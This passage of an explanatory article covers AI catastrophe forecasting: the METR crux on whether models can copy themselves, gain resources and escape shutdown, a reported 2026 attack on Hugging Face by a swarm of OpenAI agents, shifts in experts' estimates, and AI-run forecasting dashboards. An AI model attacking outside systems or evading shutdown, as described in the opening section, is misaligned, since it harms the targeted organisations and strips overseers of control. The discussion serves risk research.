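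### Rogue agents and the METR crux

Events in 2026 have also come closer to testing the METR crux. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the kind of real-world demonstration that sceptics in the study had said would persuade them more than theory. But the crux requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire the resources to keep running and escape attempts to switch them off. Breaking into another company's systems doesn't establish that they can do all three.

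People could easily disagree about whether later incidents meet that standard. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong found the criteria confusing and thought one was much harder to satisfy than the rest. The largest models run on specialized hardware, and the reader thought setting one up would take a team of human engineers. James raised another problem, that AI might have all three abilities "only barely" and that finding them would lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

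Even a clear "yes" might not bring the groups very close. If both groups responded as they predicted in 2023, the concerned group's median would stay at 25% and the sceptics' would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The gap would still be 24 points, although the concerned median would be 25 times the sceptical one instead of 250 times. The sceptics' rise could matter a great deal to a sceptic whose threshold for action was 0.5%, but not at all to one whose threshold was 5%.

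### Signs of updating

There is better evidence that forecasters have changed their minds about what AI can do than that they have changed their p(doom)s. Todd raised his forecasts during 2025. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his claim from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Neither change was about catastrophe. Amodei became more worried after the attack on Hugging Face, but he wasn't a sceptic before it.

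A rough comparison suggests that experts' estimates have not risen dramatically. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. In the institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put it at 10%, even assuming rapid progress. But different people answered the two surveys, so some experts could have become much more worried without it showing in the figures. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people again.

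A better test will come in 2030, when one of the study's cruxes resolves. The crux is whether the median superforecaster from the tournament will then give at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, up from 0.38% in 2022. If that happens, the median sceptic in the study expected to move their own estimate to 1%.

### Forecasts by AI systems

Some researchers hope that AI can provide estimates that people on both sides will take seriously. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophes every week. Each model searches the web, chooses its sources and gives a probability with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents the project as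 a response to how widely human estimates vary. It contrasts Amodei's 25% with an expert panel's 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for an AI-related catastrophe. The AI forecast that Harford reported, under 5% by 2050, came from a project of this kind.

Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But the 2023 participants didn't expect such success to settle their dispute. If AI became good at forecasting by 2030, the median concerned participant would put the probability of AI catastrophe at 26%, and the median sceptic would put it at 0.2%.

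AIRO might be more useful for finding cruxes than for supplying a single p(doom). Its models also forecast how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, and they could work through thousands of possible cruxes. Alexander says AI has yet to prove it can make conditional forecasts like these. They are hard to check because nobody can score a forecast about what would follow from rapid progress unless rapid progress happens.
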